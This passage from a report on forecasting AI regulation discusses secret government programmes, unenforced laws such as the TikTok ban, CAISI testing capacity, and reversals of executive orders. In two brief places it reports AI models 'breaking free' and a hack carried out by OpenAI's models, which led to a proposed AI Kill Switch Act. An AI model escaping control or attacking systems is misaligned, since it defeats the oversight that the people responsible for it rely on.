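**Secret decisions.** Unlike statutes, informal requests and classified projects may not be public. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that lawmakers were criticising the administration's "ad-hoc" approach as it worked on secret safety measures with the companies. Published evidence can also disappear. In the spring, the Commerce Department posted a web page about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and soon removed it.

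A lack of news reports is weak evidence against a secret programme. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that one exists and, if it does, a 50% chance that the press would discover it within a year. After a year without news, the forecaster should lower the 10% estimate to about 5%. Job advertisements for cleared staff, unexplained delays and large purchases of chips might give earlier hints.

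**Laws that officials do not enforce.** In 2024 Congress passed a law banning the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, but Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it and kept extending the deadline for about a year while his administration arranged a sale. An observer who read only the statute would have expected the app to close.

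Understaffing can leave a law unenforced, just as a lack of political will can. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, examines a proposal to require CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a launch, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concludes that the requirement would bind companies only in proportion to CAISI's capacity. The first blocked launch or large fine would be much better evidence that the government is constraining companies than the passage of such a law.

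**Reversals after elections.** Three days after the November 2024 election, the newsletter Transformer expected Trump to repeal Biden's order on AI and replace it, though nobody knew with what. He did both, but the replacement, the June order, took more than sixteen months. Forecasters who saw Biden's order as a step towards lasting regulation would have been wrong for most of that time, and those who saw its repeal as the end of government testing would have been wrong later. The June order should therefore affect a forecast for 2036 less than a statute would. Government share purchases should count for more than an order but less than a statute, because a new government can sell the shares but needs a buyer.

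**Sudden change after an incident.** On the day the AI Kill Switch Act appeared in July, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) linked it to the hack by OpenAI's models. The Act was still a bill in December. Politicians can introduce legislation within days of a shock, but many of these early signs fade when attention moves elsewhere. Forecasters should give them more weight if they last for several months.

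Real changes can also come without early signs. The export controls on Anthropic's models, for example, came ten days after an order that ruled out mandatory licensing. After such a shock, a forecaster should re-estimate how likely each indicator is on each path, because a frightened Congress might pass a law in a week that it would otherwise have debated for years.
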